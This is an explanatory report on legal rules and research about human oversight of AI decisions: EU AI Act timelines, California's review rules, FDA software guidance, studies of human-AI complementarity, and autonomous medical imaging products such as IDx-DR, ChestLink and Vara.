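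The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of it will be hard to enforce. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides whether the recruiter has four minutes or forty seconds for each applicant. An inspector can confirm that the warning exists, but it is much harder to prove that a particular bad rejection came from automation bias rather than an ordinary mistake.

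### When Article 14 starts to apply

High-risk systems do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts were due to apply at different times, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The official reasons include delays in writing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

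| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit assessment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were on the market before those dates | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems that were on the market before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |

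Under the last row, a supplier that starts selling a mammogram reader to private clinics in July 2028, and never significantly changes its design, might never have to meet Article 14, though it would still have to meet the EU's rules on medical devices. The amending regulation also envisages that the Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements for some products, including medical devices, where product safety law already gives equivalent protection.

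The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations originally had to ensure that people working with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. This weaker duty applies even to an employer whose recruiter is supposed to notice anomalies and interpret scores. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout the postponement, so a company can't treat the delay as permission to let software decide alone.

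### Human involvement in California

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22. California has come closest among the states. In 2025, its privacy agency adopted rules on the use of automated decision-making technology for significant decisions about people. According to the National Law Review, the rules give Californians the right to opt out in certain contexts and to find out how a business used the technology in a decision about them. StateScoop reported that the regulations would take effect on 1 January 2026, with extra time for some duties. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on its use.

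The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, according to the requirements quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If she meets all three conditions, the tool falls outside the definition.

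This is a better test than asking whether a human is in the loop. A clerk who clicks "approve" without reading fails it, and so does a caseworker whose manager forbids overrides. The test resembles the 2018 European guidance, but it would probably give a different answer from the SCHUFA judgment for a loan officer who reads each file properly, has full authority, and follows the score 98 times in 100. In California she counts as involved, so the rules don't apply to the lender, but an EU court that focuses on the score's effect could still find that the score determined the outcome.

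California nearly adopted something closer to the European position. According to an earlier article in the National Law Review, the agency's 2023 proposal covered any system that facilitates human decisions "in whole or in part". A later draft covered tools that were a "key factor" in a person's decision, and a credit score that banks nearly always follow would surely qualify. After broad criticism, the agency narrowed the definition again in May 2025. The final version is easier for businesses to apply, since they can train a reviewer and document her authority without working out how much the score influenced her. But for the same reason, a business can meet all the conditions and still have reviewers who change almost nothing.

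### Insurance refusals and medical software

California has a stricter rule for health insurance that specifies who must decide. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI when they review whether treatment is medically necessary, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

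Suppose a doctor requests an MRI scan and the insurer's software classifies it as unjustified. The software is not allowed to refuse the scan, so the insurer has to defer the case to a clinician. The bill expressly bans software only from making decisions that go against the patient. This fits the stakes, since a wrongly refused scan may leave the patient without a diagnosis, while an unnecessary one costs the insurer money. It is less clear whether software may approve scans alone, because the bill reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians. The bill also sets no minimum time for the clinician's review, and whether that review is more than a formality depends on how the insurer runs it.

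The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software and largely leaves it to others to choose who decides. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not regulated by the FDA as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

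The agency's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains what an independent review requires. A program might suggest a lower dose for a patient with weak kidneys and show the doctor the blood result, the published dosing guideline and any missing data, so that she can check the reasoning herself. If the program gave only the dose and a risk score of 83, she could accept or reject the suggestion but not check it, and the program would count as a device. The FDA treats urgent decisions similarly, because a doctor with seconds to act has no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

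An AI that reads mammograms fails the first condition, however well it explains its results. It is still allowed if its maker satisfies the FDA's requirements for devices, and the agency has authorised some devices that give a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The American rules therefore let medical software decide alone if its maker can produce the evidence for it. They leave a gap for software that only advises, because the fourth condition concerns what the software allows a doctor to check, and a doctor who could check the guideline may never do so.

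Governments meeting in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding.

### Does required oversight make things worse?

All of these laws except the FDA's route for devices are based on the assumption that a suitable person with enough information and authority will catch a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argued that this assumption is mostly false and that acting on it does harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be "meaningful".

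He first makes an empirical claim, that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explaining the output to them does not reliably help. He then makes a political argument, that a policy promising oversight lets an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. Few officials would propose letting software jail defendants by itself, but a proposal in which the software advises and the judge decides sounds acceptable, even if the software is badly flawed and judges seldom notice. When the errors come to light, the vendor can blame the judge for following the advice, and the judge can blame the software.

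Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, makes a similar complaint in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

There is much more evidence for the first step than for the second. To show that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, one would need cases in which an agency adopted a tool only because a person would supervise it. Such cases probably exist, but agencies rarely record what they would have done under a different law. Without those rules, some agencies might have automated the decision anyway, leaving claimants with nobody to talk to.

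One reply to Green is that involving a person makes someone accountable, because a court can question the official who signed a refusal. OQ's experience partly supports this, since she could not get a full explanation from the company that calculated her score, and the lender probably could not have given her one. But a hurried caseworker's signature provides little accountability, and disciplining the caseworker does not change the model. The argument is stronger when applied to the manager who bought the system and set the caseworker's workload.

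Contestability is a stronger reply, because handling an appeal is a different task from routine review. Green's evidence concerns people who have to spot errors among mostly correct outputs. A person handling an appeal starts with a claimant who says the output is wrong and often brings new information, such as a letter from an employer. The reviewer doesn't have to stay vigilant through hundreds of routine cases. The right to contest a decision under Article 22 may therefore protect people even where routine review would not, although it doesn't help those who never learn of an error.

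Green proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review this case before the agency goes ahead. He does not want to remove people and leave the algorithms in place. Current law requires only part of what he proposes. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which a regulator could read as requiring results, but a supplier can document the abilities the article lists without testing a reviewer. California's conditions likewise concern what reviewers know, do and may change, and neither set of rules requires a count of the errors reviewers catch.

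Some supporters of oversight might not welcome the consequences of a rule that required evidence that human review works. Suppose an agency tests its reviewers on 200 wrong AI outputs and they correct 30. The agency could give them more time or better information and test them again. If that failed, it would have to stop counting the review as a safeguard. It could then return the decision to people working without the AI, or ask the legislature for permission to automate openly, with the 170 uncorrected errors on the record.

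## Testing the person, the AI and the two together

An agency that tests its reviewers only on claims the AI got wrong learns how many errors they correct, but not how many right answers they change to wrong ones. Suppose the AI decided 2,000 claims and got 200 wrong. If the reviewers correct 30 of those errors but change 60 right answers to wrong ones, the agency ends up with 1,770 right decisions, 30 fewer than if the AI had decided alone.

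To find this out, the agency has to compare several groups on an ordinary mix of claims. In one group people decide without AI, in another the AI decides by itself, and each remaining group tries one of the arrangements under consideration. The agency should randomly assign both claims and reviewers to the groups, because reviewers who volunteer to work with the AI may differ from those who don't. It also needs a source of right answers that is independent of the people and the AI in the test, because no AI can score higher than the caseworkers if their decisions are treated as correct by definition.

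A test needs more cases to detect a smaller difference in accuracy. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a difference requires about 250 cases in each group if the true accuracies are 75% and 85%, and about 7,100 in each group if they are 75% and 77%.

Researchers often leave out the group in which the AI works alone, perhaps because nobody intends to use it that way, but including this group can change the conclusion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians; without that result, the trial might have suggested that the model had little to offer.

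### Beating the person or beating the better of the two

Suppose the agency's caseworkers, without any AI, decide 82% of the 2,000 claims correctly. The AI alone gets 90% right, and the AI with reviewers gets 88.5% right. The combination is 6.5 points more accurate than the caseworkers alone and 1.5 points less accurate than the AI alone.

The right comparison depends on what the agency is free to do. If the law requires a person to decide, a gain of 6.5 points over the caseworkers alone is a good reason to give them the AI's advice. If the agency may choose any arrangement, it should compare the combination with the caseworkers or the AI, whichever does better alone, since it could use that one instead. A combination that does better than either alone shows complementarity. Many studies report only the gain over people, which readers can easily mistake for complementarity.

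Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected experiments that had tested all three: people, AI and the combination. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale they used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{average score of the combination} - \text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

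On average, the human-AI combinations did better than people alone ($g = +0.64$, a medium to large gain) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone ($g = -0.23$, a small loss). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI ($g = +0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate ($g = -0.54$).

Two cases from the collection show the pattern well because they differed only in the task. The researchers, interface, participant pool and accuracy of the AI were the same.

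| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the arrangements, the AI gave its output and a person then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong. Their suggestion is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

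These results are now mostly of historical interest, since few of the experiments used generative AI. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, reads them and updates the averages. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results up to October 2026, from 420 papers on generative AI that hardly overlap with the earlier collection. On average, combinations again did better than people alone ($g = +0.53$) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone ($g = -0.35$).

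The loss is less certain than the gain. Only 54 of 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and leaving out the eight most unusual of those shrinks the loss to $-0.20$. The better party's score is also likely to be slightly inflated in both collections. If people and an AI are equally accurate, one will still score higher by luck in any one experiment, and the researchers then use that score as the baseline. An agency can avoid this in its own test by using half of the cases to choose the better party and the other half to make the comparison.

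In the new analysis, combinations did better against both baselines when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier collection had only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to show an effect. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with larger gains over people alone, although they had made no significant difference in the earlier collection. A re-analysis of the earlier data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), suggests that explanations help when people also find out afterwards whether they were right. All these findings come from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, so they are better used as ideas to test than as design rules.

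### Accuracy at each level of confidence

An average over all cases can't show an organisation where to use people and where to use the AI. The bird and hotel results suggest that the choice depends on who is better at the task, and the same may be true of individual cases within a task. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a way to measure this, and its latest version, from August 2026, includes a projection for newer models.

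They consider yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a claim is true. Let $x$ be the AI's calibrated probability that it is. An AI deciding alone answers "true" when $x$ is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so it is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. Now show $x$ to people, let them decide, and count how often they are right. Their accuracy at each value of $x$ is $V(x)$. The organisation should automate a case when

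$$V(x) < \max(x, 1-x)$$

and give it to a person otherwise. This is the earlier threshold for review with a cost of zero, but with the person's accuracy measured separately at each level of AI confidence, on people who have seen the AI's output.

A perfectly rational person would never fall below $\max(x, 1-x)$, because they could always copy the AI. Real people do fall below it, perhaps because they are stubborn, tired or bad at probability. The method does not need to explain the shortfall, because $V(x)$ reflects it whatever the cause.

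The researchers tried this on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans from an online panel each judged 30 claims taken from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of which were true. Beside each claim they saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time. GPT-4o had no internet access, but the participants did, along with a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance to win another $20, which increased with their accuracy.

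| AI's probability that the claim is true ($x$) | AI alone | People who see $x$ | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | People |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | People |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The lines crossed at 33% and 69%. People did better than the AI between those values and worse outside them, even though they could see the AI's probability on the screen.

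Overconfidence explains most of this. When participants were certain that a claim was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that giving people a realistic view of their own judgement would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting them to weigh the AI's probability properly would have added only 0.1 points. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a claim that the AI rated certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true.

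In September 2024 the researchers tested five arrangements on new participants, who judged eight claims under each. The table also shows results for the AI alone. The last column gives the average time people spent per claim, counting claims that no person saw.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per claim |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with AI advice | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
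| People with simplified advice (one of three probabilities) | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| Selective automation | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Selective automation, with advice on the remaining claims | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Advice alone beats people but loses to the AI, as in the meta-analyses. Selective automation beats both, achieving complementarity by 1.4 to 1.6 points. It also takes a third of the time people need alone.

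The five results were within 1.6 points of what the researchers had predicted from the July data. An organisation whose staff already see calibrated AI probabilities could therefore estimate $V(x)$ from its records, provided it knows the right answers, and predict how other arrangements would perform before trying them.

The prediction relies on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which isn't quite true. People without AI did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because claims that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for people too. The assumption would fail badly if people and AI had nearly the same information, but here their judgements were only weakly related once the researchers accounted for whether each claim was true.

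### Why advice added almost nothing

Once the AI had decided the confident cases, showing people its probability on the remaining ones raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Advice had raised accuracy by about 3.5 points when people decided every case, but nearly all of that gain came from cases where the AI was confident, such as the one at 81%. Selective automation gives those cases to the AI and leaves people with the ones it is least certain about.

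People who got no advice on the remaining claims still knew that 57% of them were true. With advice, they learned instead that one claim had a probability of 45% and another 65%. This helps only if it improves accuracy on some claims by more than it lowers it on others. In symbols, the benefit of showing the individual probabilities rather than their average is

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x)] - V(\mathbb{E}[x]).$$

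If $V$ is a straight line over the range, the benefit is zero. In the experiment, $V$ was close to straight and nearly flat between 33% and 69%, so the advice had little benefit.

The researchers also tried a more sophisticated way of combining the two. They fitted a statistical model that used each participant's stated probability and the AI's to produce the best answer it could. It reached 75.3%, hardly better than selective automation. For this task, then, the organisation could skip the advice, and would not need to design a screen for it or train people to use it.

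That conclusion depends on the shape of $V$, which could differ in other settings. A doctor who learns that an AI is unsure may look harder at the scan, and $V$ would then rise near 50%. Advice could also include more than a number. The experiment did not test an AI that points to the sentence in a source that contradicts a claim, which would give a fact-checker something to verify.

### A stronger AI and the same people

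$V(x)$ describes people, so in principle one can keep it and change the AI. Agarwal and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026. They let it search the web, ran it on 5,000 of the claims, and calculated what the best arrangement would achieve.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every claim, with AI advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
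| Selective automation with advice | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of claims sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The gain from using people, compared with full automation, falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The September experiment had measured a gain of 1.6 points for GPT-4o. People would still receive about one claim in seven, but most of those claims are near the edge of the range, where people are barely better than the AI.

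The calculation leaves out the cost of human checks. The gain averages about five points per checked claim with GPT-4o and about three with GPT-5.6 Sol. By the earlier formula, checking the whole group is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 20 times as much as a check with GPT-4o, or about 35 times as much with GPT-5.6 Sol. Full automation would probably be the better choice for a fact-checker with a backlog of trivial claims, but checking could still be worth the cost for a newspaper that might face a libel suit.

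The second row of the table may matter more to organisations that must keep a person in charge of every decision. With GPT-4o, giving people the final say on every claim did not lower accuracy compared with letting the AI decide. With GPT-5.6 Sol it would lower accuracy by 3.4 points, because people would overrule a much better AI about as readily as they overruled GPT-4o.

The assumption that people would act "as before" is shaky, because they might learn to trust an AI that is right more often, which would reduce the loss. But the projection may also overestimate people's accuracy on the claims that still go to them. The participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they could add information it lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol has already searched, so a claim it can't settle is likely to be harder for a person with a search link than one that GPT-4o couldn't settle from memory. People's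 accuracy at 50% may therefore be well below the 62% measured in 2024.

The official answers are also a weak point. The researchers examined 20 claims on which GPT-5.6 Sol had disagreed with the official answer, and judged that answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share held for all the model's disagreements, its true accuracy would be closer to 95% than 86%. The sample is small, but it shows that a strong AI becomes hard to test when the answer key contains more errors than the AI makes.

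Finally, the participants were members of the public judging politically neutral claims. Professionals may have a different $V$. The researchers contrast their result with an earlier study of radiologists, who gave too little weight to the AI but did not overrate themselves. On political claims, people might stick to their loyalties whatever probability the AI showed. An organisation can use the same method, but it has to measure $V(x)$ on its own staff and cases, and measure it again when the AI or the staff's experience of it changes.

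### When two can do better than one

Complementarity requires that people and the AI make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how different those mistakes are on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in checking AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. For each question, they compared the most common answer among three people from an online panel with the answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

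| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI on 65.3%. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0%, which is 12.7 points better than the AI alone. This maximum gain over the better party always equals the share of questions that only the person gets right or the share that only the AI gets right, whichever is smaller. If either share is near zero, even the best arrangement can gain little.

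The 12.7 points are a generous upper limit. A coin toss would be right on about half of the yes-or-no questions that the AI gets wrong, so some of the people's right answers will have been lucky guesses, which no procedure could reliably pick out.

Actual gains were far smaller. The researchers used confidence to decide whose answer to use, testing 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures. On average, the result was 0.3 points worse than the better of the person and the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with some of the same researchers, found a gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of that study's questions, and the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

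Showing people the AI's work made them worse at correcting its errors. When Shi and colleagues gave people three candidate answers from the AI, with reasons, their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the questions it got right, their accuracy rose by about seven points. Overall accuracy barely changed, so measuring only the total would have hidden this drop. Splitting each question into smaller ones, with the AI filling in most of the answers, had a similar effect. The comparison between the people in each condition was not controlled, but the drops are large.

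#### Who is right when they disagree

If a person and an AI give the same answer, and that answer stands, their combination can't improve on either of them for that case. Any gain has to come from disagreements. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into an exact condition for yes-or-no decisions. Compared with the AI alone, the combination gains a right answer whenever it sides with a person who is right, and loses one whenever it sides with a person who is wrong:

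$$\text{gain over the AI} = P(\text{sides with the person, who is right}) - P(\text{sides with the person, who is wrong}).$$

The gain over the person has the same form, with the roles reversed. Complementarity therefore requires that the person be right more than half the time both when overriding the AI and when switching to its answer. The condition does not include either party's overall accuracy.

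Applying this requires knowing what people thought before they saw the AI's output. The researchers found seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. Three showed complementarity. In one of them, endoscopists looked at video clips of growths in the bowel. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own view 1,205 times and were right 954 times. They switched to the AI's view 1,367 times and were right 827 times. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% on their own and 73% for the AI.

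In a study of knee scans, the AI was right 80% of the time and the radiologists 76%. The radiologists stuck to their own view against the AI 440 times but were right in only 202 of those cases. The final accuracy was 77%, lower than the 80% they would have reached by following the AI every time.

The clinicians in these four failures suffered mainly from underreliance, which means rejecting AI advice that is right. Overreliance, or accepting advice that is wrong, caused far fewer errors. The radiologists held on to a wrong answer against the AI's right one 238 times and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times, and the other three failures look similar. These counts suggest a different explanation from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Having to commit to a diagnosis first may have made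 the clinicians more stubborn, so the balance could be different for people who see the AI's answer at the start.

In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and in all three successes the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. Seven studies are too few to prove much, but the 2024 meta-analysis found the same split. It also makes sense arithmetically. When an AI is right 95% of the time, a person who overrides it at random will nearly always be wrong, so they must choose their overrides very well to be right more than half the time.

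#### Why confidence scores are not enough

Letting the more confident party settle these disagreements can do worse than following the less accurate party, even when both give calibrated probabilities. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that this is true of any fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

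The reason is that calibration describes each party separately. Suppose a radiologist says there is a 70% chance of a fracture and the AI says 20%. If she is calibrated, 70% of all the scans she rates that way have a fracture, but the share may be very different among the ones the AI rates at 20%. To know how to handle those scans, a hospital needs records of the outcomes when the two disagreed in this way. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all arrangements except those in which one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors.

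#### How much they both know already

Two parties who look at the same evidence will tend to make the same mistakes. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure this as overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{pieces of evidence that both use}}{\text{pieces of evidence that the AI uses}}.$$

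They give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has looked at a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, which may be too low to start treatment. If both flag it, and they have used unrelated evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%, which can justify treatment.

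Now suppose the doctor and the AI used exactly the same evidence in the same way. The AI then flags every patient the doctor flags, so its flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83%, so the AI can make her decision worse without giving her any false information. She may give a dangerous drug to someone who is very likely healthy.

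Amin and colleagues express the general result as a subtraction:

$$\text{gain from advice} = \text{value of what the AI adds} - \text{cost of misusing it}.$$

The first term, which is never negative, is what a perfectly rational person could gain by adding the AI's output to their own knowledge. The second is the loss from combining the two badly, for example by counting the same evidence twice. Advice makes decisions worse when the second term is larger than the first.

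They then work out what happens as an AI improves while people go on double-counting. With little overlap, advice helps from the start, until the AI becomes so good that it does better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI's advice makes people do worse, so the organisation should withhold it. A better AI is worth consulting, and an even better one should decide alone. With high overlap, advice is never the best choice, so the organisation should switch directly from people alone to AI alone. In every case, it is eventually best to let the AI decide alone, unless people get better at using it. In this simple model, both parties estimate a single number and people always make the same kind of mistake, so it can't be used to predict when any of these switches will happen in a real clinic or agency.

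Overlap also depends on how an organisation sets up the work. It is almost complete when a caseworker sees only the form that the AI has processed, and much lower when the caseworker can also phone the claimant, so an agency should test the two arrangements separately.

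## Letting the AI decide alone

A test may show that the AI does best on some cases without a person, as GPT-4o did on the claims it was confident about. An organisation that acts on this result stops seeing those cases, so it has to plan for mistakes that no reviewer will notice. It needs:

- a bounded class of cases, such as screening mammograms of women aged 50 to 69 who have no symptoms;
- a limit on errors, fixed before any results come in, for instance one missed cancer per 2,000 cleared women;
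- evidence from the same mode of use, since an AI that helps a radiologist may do worse without one;
- a way to find out how the decisions turned out, including the ones nobody looked at;
- a fallback that people can staff at short notice.

Three medical products show how companies have tried to meet these conditions.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's retinas, and the software gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images.

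Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, published the main trial with colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff new to eye imaging took the photographs, so the trial tested the software as clinics would later use it. To check the software's results, specialist photographers took better images of the same eyes, and an independent centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers decided in advance that, to pass, the software had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of people without it.

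Of the 819 people in the main analysis, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 173 of them (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). It missed 25 people, so about one in 23 of those with a negative result had more than mild retinopathy.

Patients with a negative result should come back in 12 months, so that rate is less alarming than it would be if the result were final. The disease usually progresses slowly, so another test a year later will often catch a missed case in time. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, who examines them and decides on treatment, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. If the photographs are unreadable, the staff retake them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If the images are still too poor, the AI gives no result and the patient needs an eye examination instead, as happened with about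 4% of participants.

### Clearing only the clearly normal

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian firm Oxipit, decides much less. It produces the final report only for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and does so "without any involvement from a human doctor", according to Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* A radiologist reads the rest as usual. The software never diagnoses a disease alone, so the serious mistake it can make is to call an abnormal X-ray normal. It has a CE mark, which allows its sale in Europe, and the imaging company Sectra now owns it, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

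At a new hospital, Oxipit first runs ChestLink on the hospital's old X-rays to estimate what share it could clear. That share varies a lot, and it is smaller at hospitals with sicker patients because fewer of their X-rays are normal. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes a Danish study of 1,529 patients in which radiologists considered only 429 of the X-rays normal. ChestLink cleared 120 of those, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. In Finnish primary care, about half of 9,579 X-rays were normal, and ChestLink cleared 36.4% of the normal ones, or nearly 18% of the total.

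Oxipit reports that the software had a sensitivity of 99.8% in the Finnish study, meaning that it left 99.8% of abnormal X-rays for a radiologist. A hospital also needs to know what share of the cleared X-rays are abnormal. The software missed 0.2% of about 4,900 abnormal X-rays, or about ten. It cleared about 1,700 X-rays in total, so roughly one in 170 of those was abnormal. According to Oxipit, none of the misses was critical.

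A larger British study gives a better idea of how often a miss matters. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays that clinicians had also reported as normal and 426 that they had reported as abnormal. Of those 426 disagreements, 15 were clinically significant, or about one for every 680 X-rays cleared. Some of the disagreements may have been the clinicians' mistakes, and the comparison doesn't count findings that both missed.

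Oxipit also reported no clinically relevant errors across more than 500,000 X-rays in pilot use, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. That is hard to accept as stated, since the error rate in the British results would have produced dozens of errors. The strength of Oxipit's evidence depends largely on how many of the 500,000 X-rays the software cleared and how carefully anyone checked the cleared ones.

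TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026) reported that Vara, a company in Berlin, received a CE certificate for the same approach to mammograms on 2 September 2026. Vara estimates that about 97% of the mammograms that pairs of radiologists read in European screening are normal. Its software may now report the clearly normal ones by itself, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers only organised screening, so the software is not allowed to clear a woman who comes in with a lump. Each country's guidelines determine whether its screening programme may use the software this way, and Vara does not expect programmes to do so straight away.

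| System | What the AI settles alone | What goes to a person | When a wrong "normal" may come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether to refer the patient or retest in a year | Positive and unreadable results | At the next test, 12 months later |
| ChestLink | Clearly normal chest X-rays | All other X-rays | When the patient's symptoms persist |
| Vara | Clearly normal screening mammograms | All other mammograms | When symptoms appear, or at the next screening |

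Vara's misses are likely to stay hidden longer than ChestLink's. A woman with a normal screening letter has no symptoms and no further appointment, whereas a chest X-ray patient usually has a doctor who ordered the scan and will look again if the symptoms don't go away.

### Evidence from a different configuration

Vara cites a study called PRAIM as the foundation for its certificate. PRAIM covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and radiologists used Vara's software for 260,739 of them. With the AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3.

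These results are impressive for radiologists who use the software, but as The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, with radiologists still responsible for every mammogram.

The PRAIM paper, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describes software that marked mammograms as normal or suspicious when its confidence was high and made no prediction otherwise. The suspicious marks helped by acting as a safety net for cancers that a radiologist might overlook, whereas autonomous triage depends on the normal marks being right.

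Suppose that in 100,000 women the safety net finds 100 extra cancers. The images marked normal might contain 30 cancers or 130. As long as the radiologists catch these, a study of supported reading will show nearly the same gain in both cases. If no radiologist opens the images marked normal, the programme will miss all 30 or all 130.

PRAIM also let radiologists choose when to use the AI, and they may have used it more for some kinds of mammogram than for others. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but only random assignment would have accounted for the rest.

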